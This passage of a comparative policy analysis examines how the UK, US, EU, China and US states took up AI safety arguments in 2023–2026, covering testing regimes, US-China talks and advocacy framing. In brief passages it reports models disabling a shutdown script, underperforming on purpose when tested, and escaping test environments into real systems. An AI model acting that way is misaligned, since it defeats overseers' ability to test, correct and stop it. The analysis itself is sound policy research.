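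TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September, with a preface that refers to Xi's four questions. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI has already begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to foresee and control it. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. It also describes reported cases in which a model disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and models broke out of test environments into real systems. The last description fits the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Two years earlier, TC260 had said only that it could not rule out such dangers.

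In the same chapter, a few pages after discussing models that resist shutdown, TC260 lists the very different risk that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It also uses the term "alignment" broadly. Safety researchers usually mean giving a model goals that match what people want, but TC260 warns that false or biased training data can spoil a model's alignment and even lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political speech.

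TC260 also puts limits on caution. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority" and proposes sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can try new technology and correct their mistakes.

### What developers must do before release

None of the three frameworks is binding. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview reposted by 华侨网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the latest one to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. The guidelines on agents are more specific, but they aren't binding either.

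The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must complete these steps before launch:

1. Assess the service's *anquan*, normally using the national standard for chatbots and similar services. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights.
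2. Test the answers. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses questions it should refuse without refusing too many harmless ones.
3. File the results with the local branch of the CAC, which can test the service itself before passing the application to the national office.

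The official word for the last step means "filing", but a company cannot launch such a service until the regulator accepts the file. China therefore requires approval before release, which Britain, the United States and the EU do not. The review mainly covers content, so a model could pass by answering political questions correctly and still be able to break into a bank or resist shutdown. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a break-in during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

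This could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after publishing its first framework, TC260 produced a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some were in force by the following autumn. The CAC could add a test of hacking ability or deception to its existing process without creating a new agency. But the standards TC260 finished first covered labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that priority to change.

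### A network instead of an institute

China has no direct equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese organisations introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to similar institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a "research network", which is a better description than "association".

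The Chinese association mostly represents its members abroad and brings their experts together. Its members do the testing in their own laboratories, whereas the British institute has its own testers. The association has no power to demand a model for testing, and a poor result does not oblige the CAC to act.

This arrangement gives foreign researchers someone to talk to and lets ministers hear their ideas without committing themselves. A network can also draw on several laboratories that a single new institute would have had to compete with. But a foreign government with an urgent warning about a model would still need to find an official with authority to act on it. When the United States and China set up a channel for AI incidents, economic officials led the talks.

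### The talks of 2026

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject again in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

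Trump's public position was different. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always be "under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, the two sides could also work together against misuse.

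The summit produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced the first, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November and is named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments confirmed the second, a communication channel for incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could be useful even if the two governments disagree about everything else. If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

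The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

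The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The reported agreement resembles a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

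Keeping humans in control of weapons would not prevent loss of control in the sense safety researchers mean. An army could keep an officer in charge of every decision to attack, and a laboratory could still lose control of a model.

### Concern or positioning?

China's language about human control has obvious diplomatic uses. Five days after Xi announced the 2023 initiative, China's permanent representative asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and has presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and argues that talk of human control let Beijing look like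 the responsible power there. China can criticise American companies for recklessness and the American government for withholding technology, without slowing its own developers. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic.

Roytburg also describes Xi's White House remark as echoing speeches made at the UN Security Council a day earlier. But almost the same words were in the 2023 initiative, in Xi's July speech and in the framework TC260 had published ten days before, so the phrase was already established Chinese policy, whatever its purpose.

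The case that the Chinese government is really concerned about AI safety rests mostly on documents that few foreigners read. The frameworks have English translations, but Sheehan and Singer conclude that their main audience is Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. Even the 2023 initiative had a domestic use. Within weeks, a CAC official told a standards meeting to treat it as a guide for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. If the government only wanted to impress foreigners, it would have little reason to tell its own engineers about models that disable shutdown scripts.

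The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, because a system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. It already has grounds for concern about Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

The evidence supports a mixture of the two readings. Officials and scientists seem to take loss of control seriously enough to study it and write about it in detail, while the leadership uses the subject where it helps with other aims. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, concludes that national security and ideological conformity came ahead of the safety experts' agenda in China. Nothing in the 2026 documents contradicts that ranking, because China has not yet given up anything it values to prevent loss of control.

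Asking for chips doesn't distinguish the readings, since a government that sincerely feared catastrophe would still want them. Refusing inspections is also ambiguous, because China might fear loss of control and still suspect that American inspectors were spies. Actions that required sacrifices at home would be more informative. The CAC could require tests for deception and self-copying before release, and hold back a leading Chinese model that failed them. It could stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, even though open models are central to China's appeal to developing countries. Chinese officials could also use the new channel to report the escape of a Chinese model before anyone else discovered it.

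The next serious quarrel with Washington will be another test. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. If it suspends the AI channel for a similar reason, that would suggest it sees the channel as a favour to the United States rather than as protection for itself.

The clearest evidence may come from future AI legislation. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. A requirement that developers show they can stop a model, including one still in the laboratory, would bind Chinese companies and be of little use in negotiations with Trump.

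## What the cases have in common and where they differ

China reviews public chatbots before launch, mostly for content, while the European Union lets developers release models first but can have a dangerous one withdrawn. The table compares all eight cases on threat, responsibility, remedy, force and authority, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Who took up the argument | Threat | Who is responsible | Remedy | How binding | Who decides, and how openly | Outcome |
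|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ministers of both main parties, with safety researchers on staff | Misuse now, loss of control later | Hostile users; developers | Tests before release | Voluntary | Ministers and the institute; some results private | Institute survives; no AI law |
| US pre-release testing | White House, Treasury, security agencies | Hacking | Criminals and hostile states | Up to 30 days' government access | Voluntary on paper, with strong pressure | NSA and White House; secret benchmark, unpublished framework | In use |
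| US export controls | China hawks, then the Commerce Department | Chinese military power; later, hacking | China; later, Anthropic | Withhold chips; withdraw models | Binding | Commerce; unpublished order to Anthropic | Chip limits loosened; models back after 18 days |
| California and New York | Democratic legislators, safety groups, progressive allies | Misuse and loss of control | Large developers | Published safety plans, incident reports | Law, with modest fines | Developers write the plans, states enforce; partly public | One law in force, one from January 2027 |
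| Federal preemption | AI companies, some members of Congress | Misuse, loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development | Large developers | Federal tests or audits in place of state laws | Would bind | Congress, then testers or auditors; partly public | Not passed |
| "Pro-human" alliance | Unions, faith groups, populists, the Future of Life Institute | Replacement of people, loss of control, harm to children | AI companies and their owners | Ban on superintelligence; liability | Would bind | Scientists, the public, a new federal department; openly | Bill introduced, not passed |
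| EU AI Act | Parliament, safety and rights groups, smaller companies | Misuse, loss of control, manipulation | Developers of the largest models | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Law, with large fines and withdrawal | AI Office, advised by experts; published rules | In force; no formal proceedings yet |
| China | Party leadership, internet regulator | Instability, misuse, loss of control, foreign pressure | Developers, users, foreign governments | Content review before launch; advice on control | Review binds, advice does not | Regulator; published standards | Broader law under study |

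### Patterns and exceptions

Loss of control is part of the stated threat in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are the two American cases in which officials were mainly worried about foreign enemies. Yet governments have acted more forcefully on misuse. The US government was worried about hacking when it delayed GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic withdraw its newest models. No government in the eight cases has stopped a model because it might escape control.

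Work on misuse also survives changes of government better. In November 2024, under Biden, the US AI Safety Institute formed a taskforce to test AI for national security risks. NIST reports that by May 2026, under Trump, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. The institute's name no longer included "safety" by then, but according to Tom's Hardware its core work was largely the same, testing whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons.

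The EU is an exception, because its code of practice treats loss of control and misuse alike and the same fines apply to both. The Pro-Human Declaration reverses the usual order, since it demands off-switches but has no principle on hacking.

In California and New York, disclosure requirements became law but a duty to prevent disasters did not. Supporters needed the signatures of governors who wanted to protect the industry, and publishing a plan is a small burden for a developer. The pattern doesn't hold in Brussels, where the duty to reduce risks survived lobbying, or in the federal government, which obtained access to models while cutting disclosure. A Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told its testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Developers may still face liability,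 given California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI.

So far the federal government has gone to court over a state's algorithmic discrimination rules rather than a disclosure law. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The administration may object less to disclosure laws, or it may have chosen the Colorado case only because there was already a lawsuit to join.

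In the American cases, involving security agencies brought stronger powers and less openness. Under Trump's testing order, developers are to receive their results only "as appropriate", with no deadline for an answer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The government also never published its June order to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes that order as a letter to one company, so other developers could not read it to learn what they might face.

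Britain and the EU show that neither result is inevitable. Britain put "security" in its institute's name without giving it any power over companies, and the institute still publishes a good deal. The EU has stronger legal powers than the British or American testers, and it got them through ordinary legislation with published rules. The security route is faster. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in one evening, while the EU needed more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforcement.

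Most coalitions also blame the same groups they blamed before taking up AI safety arguments. Security officials blame hostile states, and unions blame employers and technology companies. This fits Sabatier's expectation that a coalition will protect its beliefs about what causes a problem and who is responsible. AI companies are the exception, since their plans for federal rules put duties on themselves, although a company gives up little by supporting a rule it already follows.

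### Which words appear near "safety"

The table depends on a reader's judgement of what each policy means. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tried to measure differences between policies by counting words. They collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Their program treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms, then linked terms that appeared in the same 15-term window more often than chance would predict.

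Guo and Zhang used three measures. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term links to directly. The EU's "high risk" scored 0.37 because it linked to 18 of the 49 other terms in the network. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang used it to find where a government does its practical work. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how closely two terms are associated, on a scale from −1 to 1.

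| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.37) | Risk (0.39) | *Anquan* (0.29) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.45) | Education (0.44) | Generated content (0.48) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan*, by NPMI | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

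An invented example shows how NPMI is calculated. Suppose some texts produce 800 windows. "Safety" is in 100 of them, "health" is in 50, and both are in 25. If the two words were unrelated, they would be expected to share 6.25 windows (100 × 50 ÷ 800). They share four times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. If both words appeared only in those 25 windows, the same calculation would give 5. Dividing 2 by 5 gives an NPMI of 0.4.

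Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word to mean different things. On their reading, the EU certifies a product that must not injure anyone, the United States improves a system that must work reliably, and China keeps society stable. They argue that international coordination fails, even when the governments want to cooperate, because they are not regulating the same thing.

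The American result is much weaker than the score makes it look. A word used once is counted in 15 windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 American windows. The texts therefore seem to use each word only once, near "safety", possibly in the same sentence. The same calculation gives about nine uses of "stability" in the Chinese texts. The European result is stronger because "health" appears 83 times, but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law.

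The windows are also probably wider than the single clause Guo and Zhang intended. Their scores imply about 7,400 windows for all the EU texts, but the AI Act alone has tens of thousands of words. The program must have dropped most words before counting, so terms in the same window could be several sentences apart.

The American texts are also mostly from the Biden period. The only one that Guo and Zhang name is Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The most frequent American term is "automated system", a phrase from the subtitle of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Biden's White House published in 2022. Trump's testing order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not contain the word "safety", so the method would find no neighbours for that word there. The word had no single meaning even in Biden's order, which Tech Policy Press describes as the work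 of several communities, each with its own interpretation of safety.

A larger problem is inferring how governments act from the words they use. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts show what officials intend, which may differ from what they do, and they recommend case studies as a check. The cases here give mixed support for the inference. In China the words match the practice, since "filing" is close to *anquan* in the texts and developers must file their tests with the regulator. In Britain a minister changed the word, but the work changed much less. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents despite their different vocabularies, though Guo and Zhang could answer that neither government has explained which incidents count.

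### Interests and institutions

The interests of the adopting coalition explain the pro-human alliance best. Its Declaration included the new members' concerns and left out extinction, which was not a particular concern of theirs. Interests also help explain who acted in Washington. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI policy, but she was receptive when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the danger that Mythos posed to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

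Interests explain the British case least well. Ministers wanted growth and good relations with Trump. Neither aim required more research on loss of control, yet their institute did more of it. It is also too easy to find an interest that fits a position once a group has taken it. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, then for relief from state laws, and then for compulsory federal tests, and each request can be given a commercial motive. A fair test would be to state a group's interests first and then predict its position from them.

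An explanation based on institutional form fits China best. The internet regulator already reviewed online content, and its binding rules for AI extend that review to chatbots. Lake's idea of institutional filtering applies the same reasoning to the EU.

But institutions can't explain why the White House told Congress in March 2026 to create no new AI regulator and was discussing licences by May, since the agencies and their legal powers hadn't changed. They also don't easily explain why the British and American institutes diverged, since the two began within days of each other with similar tasks and no power over companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute now has almost six times the funding, more than three times the staff, and more influence within its government.

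The American centre tested models but had little influence over what happened to them. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle between people with influence over the president. Two similarly designed institutions therefore fared differently under different politicians. This doesn't prove that institutions are unimportant, since a legal mandate might have protected the American centre.

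### Great-power rivalry

Kalish's thesis, *Existential Risk*, uses rivalry to explain why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish says the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community. In his account, Biden's government was receptive at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a return to strategic thinking followed. China supported ethical principles and gave experts official roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can push aside even a strong expert community when its aims conflict with their pursuit of power.

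The chip controls fit this argument best. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to two ideas: that governments can control AI through hardware, and that the United States should exploit its hold on technologies that rivals need. Safety researchers had intended the first idea to apply to every developer, but officials applied it mainly to China. Rivalry would also explain why Trump refused to sign the first testing order, which he said would endanger the American lead.

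Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for the H200 sales, because a government thinking only about rivalry would not sell China powerful chips for a quarter of the revenue. It also explains little about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which was mostly about how to regulate a Californian industry.

Kalish finished in April 2025, a year before Mythos, so he could not consider what the US government did afterward. If his argument is that rivalry with China must prevent Washington from restraining its own companies, the events of 2026 refute it. The rivalry was as intense as before, but the government expanded its testing, asked OpenAI to wait and made Anthropic withdraw two models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new testing agreements a sharp change from putting speed first to beat China.

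Kalish's narrower claim, about the experts, has held up better. The government adopted the experts' remedy but assigned it to intelligence and finance officials, left loss of control out of the testing order, and removed a safety researcher from running its testing centre. Rivalry apparently didn't stop the government from acting, but it influenced which danger the government acted on and whom it trusted to do the work.

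Even this weaker version is only one of several possible explanations. Safety researchers disagreed about what would cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it, so they might have struggled to direct policy even without rivalry. Rivalry is also hard to separate from commercial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies and investors promoted the contest with China in newspaper advertisements and policy papers. Marc Andreessen made the risk of Chinese dominance his main argument against safety regulation. An official who cites China as a reason to avoid a rule may be making a strategic judgement, repeating a company's argument, or both.

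Experts in China kept some influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits Chinese scientists with making AI safety a legitimate policy concern, though one that ranked below economic growth. Growth is a domestic aim as well as a means of competing with rivals, so that ranking only partly supports Kalish. Contacts between Chinese and American researchers also increased while cooperation between their governments collapsed, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Joint research is not the same as policy influence, but a network whose work was growing is hard to describe as sidelined.

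### Sudden displays of capability

Mythos is the clearest example of a new ability changing policy. The Trump administration had opposed oversight for more than a year, but within two months of Anthropic announcing the model, it had issued a testing order. In early May, Fortune (2026) attributed the reversal mainly to the model's hacking ability, along with broader fears of misuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects this to happen again. He told Transformer that policy may stand still until "some scary thing happens", and then move quickly.

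Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the accelerationists as losing influence. In June, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the signed order as a major departure, while CSIS thought that worry about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. CSIS was right about the text of the order, which is voluntary. But by the end of June the government had blocked Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit one of its own, so policy had moved further than the text suggested.

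SB 53 is the hardest case for this explanation. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and no single display of AI ability explains why he decided differently. A working group's report and a weaker bill explain the change better. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also fits the explanation poorly. It might have affected policy on loss of control as Mythos affected policy on hacking. It led to investigations in California and Brussels, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response and the published terms of the federal testing scheme had not changed.

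Displays of capability seem to explain the timing of government action better than its content. Security officials responded to the Mythos model by designing a secret testing scheme, while Lori Trahan responded by helping draft a bill with audits and incident reports. They responded differently because they had different interests and powers.

### Failures that leave no trace

The eight cases were chosen because safety arguments appeared in them, so they can't show how often such arguments fail unnoticed. If an adviser warned a finance minister about loss of control and the minister ignored the warning, there would be no bill, veto or institute to study. The cases include defeats, such as the veto of SB 1047, but only ones that attracted a great deal of attention.

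The table may leave out many cases. CSIS notes that American state legislators have proposed hundreds of bills on AI, but the table covers laws from only two states. It also has no row for Japan, India or any country in Africa or Latin America. To estimate a success rate, a researcher could take every AI bill introduced in several legislatures during the same two years, record which hearings included an argument about catastrophe, and track every bill to its final outcome.

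The eight cases also influenced one another. Five of them are American, Mythos affected at least three, New York copied much of California's law, and Britain's access to models depends partly on Washington. The loss-of-control argument appears in six of the eight cases, but some of those governments and campaigners may have taken it from the same few scientists and documents.

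## Whether safety advocates should reframe their case to win allies

Most coalitions changed the catastrophic-risk argument as they took it up, and safety advocates disagree about whether to help them change it. An advocate can seek a majority by talking about children, jobs or electricity bills, hoping that the resulting law also restrains dangerous AI, or can describe the risk of extinction plainly and accept a smaller audience. Researchers and pollsters have tested some of these messages on legislators and the public, but most of the tests measured outcomes that are much easier to achieve than a change in the law.

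### Votes that experts lack

The case for broad alliances starts from low public concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome, which in the United States favours the technology industry. Surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 found that the public considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

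Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that advocates should start from those worries and build public demand for regulation. For example, legislators who want to prevent another teenager's suicide might require testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. These measures could later help guard against loss of control. Their model is environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda.

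That analogy proves little, as Trippenbach and colleagues accept. The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 is better evidence, because safety advocates could not have won that fight alone. But they and their allies only had to stop a clause they all disliked, whereas passing a law would have required them to agree on what it should contain.

### When the shared word needs a definition

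The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls alliances that avoid settling such questions "conflationary alliances." In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023), he recalls asking about 30 people, mostly academics, what they meant when they called themselves conscious, and getting 17 different answers. Nearly everyone considered consciousness valuable, and most were surprised to hear what other people meant by it. Critch kept few notes and calls his method extremely informal, so the numbers are weak evidence.

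His explanation of how such alliances work doesn't depend on the numbers. People who value different things can all agree that something is important if the word for it is vague enough. The more meanings the word has, the larger the alliance can grow. Asking for a definition could split the alliance, so its members discourage it, deliberately or out of habit.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch suggests that "safety" may be another word that unites people who mean different things by it. If so, an alliance for safe AI will have difficulty when it tries to write a law. A parent, a trade unionist and a safety researcher can all campaign for safe AI, but a bill has to specify whether an unsafe model is one that flatters a lonely teenager, replaces a call-centre worker or resists being shut down. The alliance may break up at that point, or it may hold together and help pass a law about a danger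 that the researcher considers minor.

Broad alliances don't have to depend on confusion. Critch mentions the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons, and accepts that it need not involve conflation. The shared support for outside audits fits this description, as long as critics of biased algorithms and safety researchers know that they want the auditors to look for different things. In practice, Critch openly acknowledges that people may mean different things by a word and that all the meanings deserve attention. An alliance that did this early would probably be smaller, but before anyone drafted a bill, its members would know what each of them needed from it.

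### What alliances cost an expert

Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, worries more about what alliances do to the experts who join them. In 2023, he writes, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were grateful to the safety researchers who explained it and also advised them about catastrophe. By the Paris summit in February 2025, politicians knew more about AI, or thought they did, and could easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Experts had become ordinary advocates, without much to bargain with. Voters approved of safety rules but gave them low priority, Democrats did not campaign on them, and the rules were too costly to pass quietly with support from both parties.

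Leicht warns safety advocates against allying with workers who fear for their jobs or environmentalists who oppose data centres. Opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular effect of a broad law, such as start-ups going out of business, and use those failures against it in the next fight. He is just as sceptical of new labels. Legislators would notice if the head of "AI safety" returned to Congress as the head of "AI security" and asked for the same restrictions. He thinks advocates would have to give up part of their agenda to win over conservatives, and he asks whether they are willing to drop their worries about arms races.

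Events have supported Leicht's point about reputations, since Collin Burns lost his post at the American testing centre partly because of his ties to Anthropic. But keeping away from unions and environmentalists would not have saved Burns's job. Leicht also doubted that state legislation could affect the course of AI much, but California's SB 53 has had more influence than he expected, as it has since become a starting point for OpenAI's proposed federal rules. The problems he predicts could still appear, since most of the alliances are less than two years old.

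### Telling politicians about extinction

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the ControlAI campaign in the British Parliament, sees most of this discussion as a way of avoiding the subject. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive. Most of the politicians ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Experts had advised the group to talk about current issues instead, assuming that politicians would not listen to anything so extreme. By February 2026, 112 British lawmakers had supported the campaign, and the House of Lords had held two debates on the subject in one month.

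Alfour also considers it dishonest for people at policy organisations to believe that AI may kill everyone and not make that clear to politicians. ControlAI itself once campaigned against deepfakes, and a critic commenting on his essay accused it of exaggerating that danger to slow AI down. Alfour denied it, but the accusation shows a risk of reframing, whether or not the campaign succeeds. People who later discover an advocate's main concern may doubt the sincerity of everything else the advocate told them.

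Another critic in the discussion counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found one speech about superintelligence. A third reader distinguished signing a statement, which is easy for a politician, from passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that he was mainly arguing that experts had been wrong to call the subject unmentionable. The signatures establish that, but they don't show that plain speaking produces laws.

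### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object even to sincere talk of extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the scholarly reply *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Such talk is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, letting companies turn discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to propose laws about AI that does not exist yet.

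Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the first effect. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and add that investment could also pay for work on present harms. They respond to the second by pointing out that many academics and others with no product to sell signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a side in the dispute, but readers can check the paper's reasoning. A more general reply is the title of a LessWrong essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

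Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in 2024. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories differed only in topic.

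The headlines about existential risk raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised estimates of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The only result that supports the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, the largest, did not replicate it. Respondents thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read.

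People in the experiments read five headlines once, so the results don't show the effect of years of news coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could rate both highly. A minister with a limited staff, or a parliament with time for one AI bill, has to choose between them, and much of the distraction argument is about such choices. Among the cases, work on present harms lost ground in Britain and the EU but not in California. The experiments make it unlikely that warnings about extinction stop ordinary people from caring about bias, but they don't test how such warnings affect a government's agenda.

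### Getting a legislator's attention

Some of the researchers who studied subsystem shopping had earlier tested what makes politicians open a message about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message told a story, offered expert information or just described the think tank, and it emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

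Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better than expert information. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description, about 134 would have responded to a story. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition, regardless of party.

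These results are evidence against the idea that politicians will listen only to economic or security arguments. But none of the reported stories was about catastrophe, and legislators can click on a link about a policy they oppose. Stories don't always help, either. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that in trials with emails about substance use, legislators clicked more often when senders described a personal experience, but not when they told someone else's story. If that holds for AI, a researcher who resigned over safety may get more attention than a think tank that describes the resignation.

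### Messages that move the public

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs came first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, particularly among Trump voters, so misuse was again more compelling than loss of control.

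The method ranks messages against each other, not against a control group, so the lowest-ranked one may still persuade people. Hoes and Gilardi, who used a control group, found that headlines about existential risk changed what people believed. The ranking paper also relies on what respondents said they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. Staff at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper, and its result supports the strategy they recommend.

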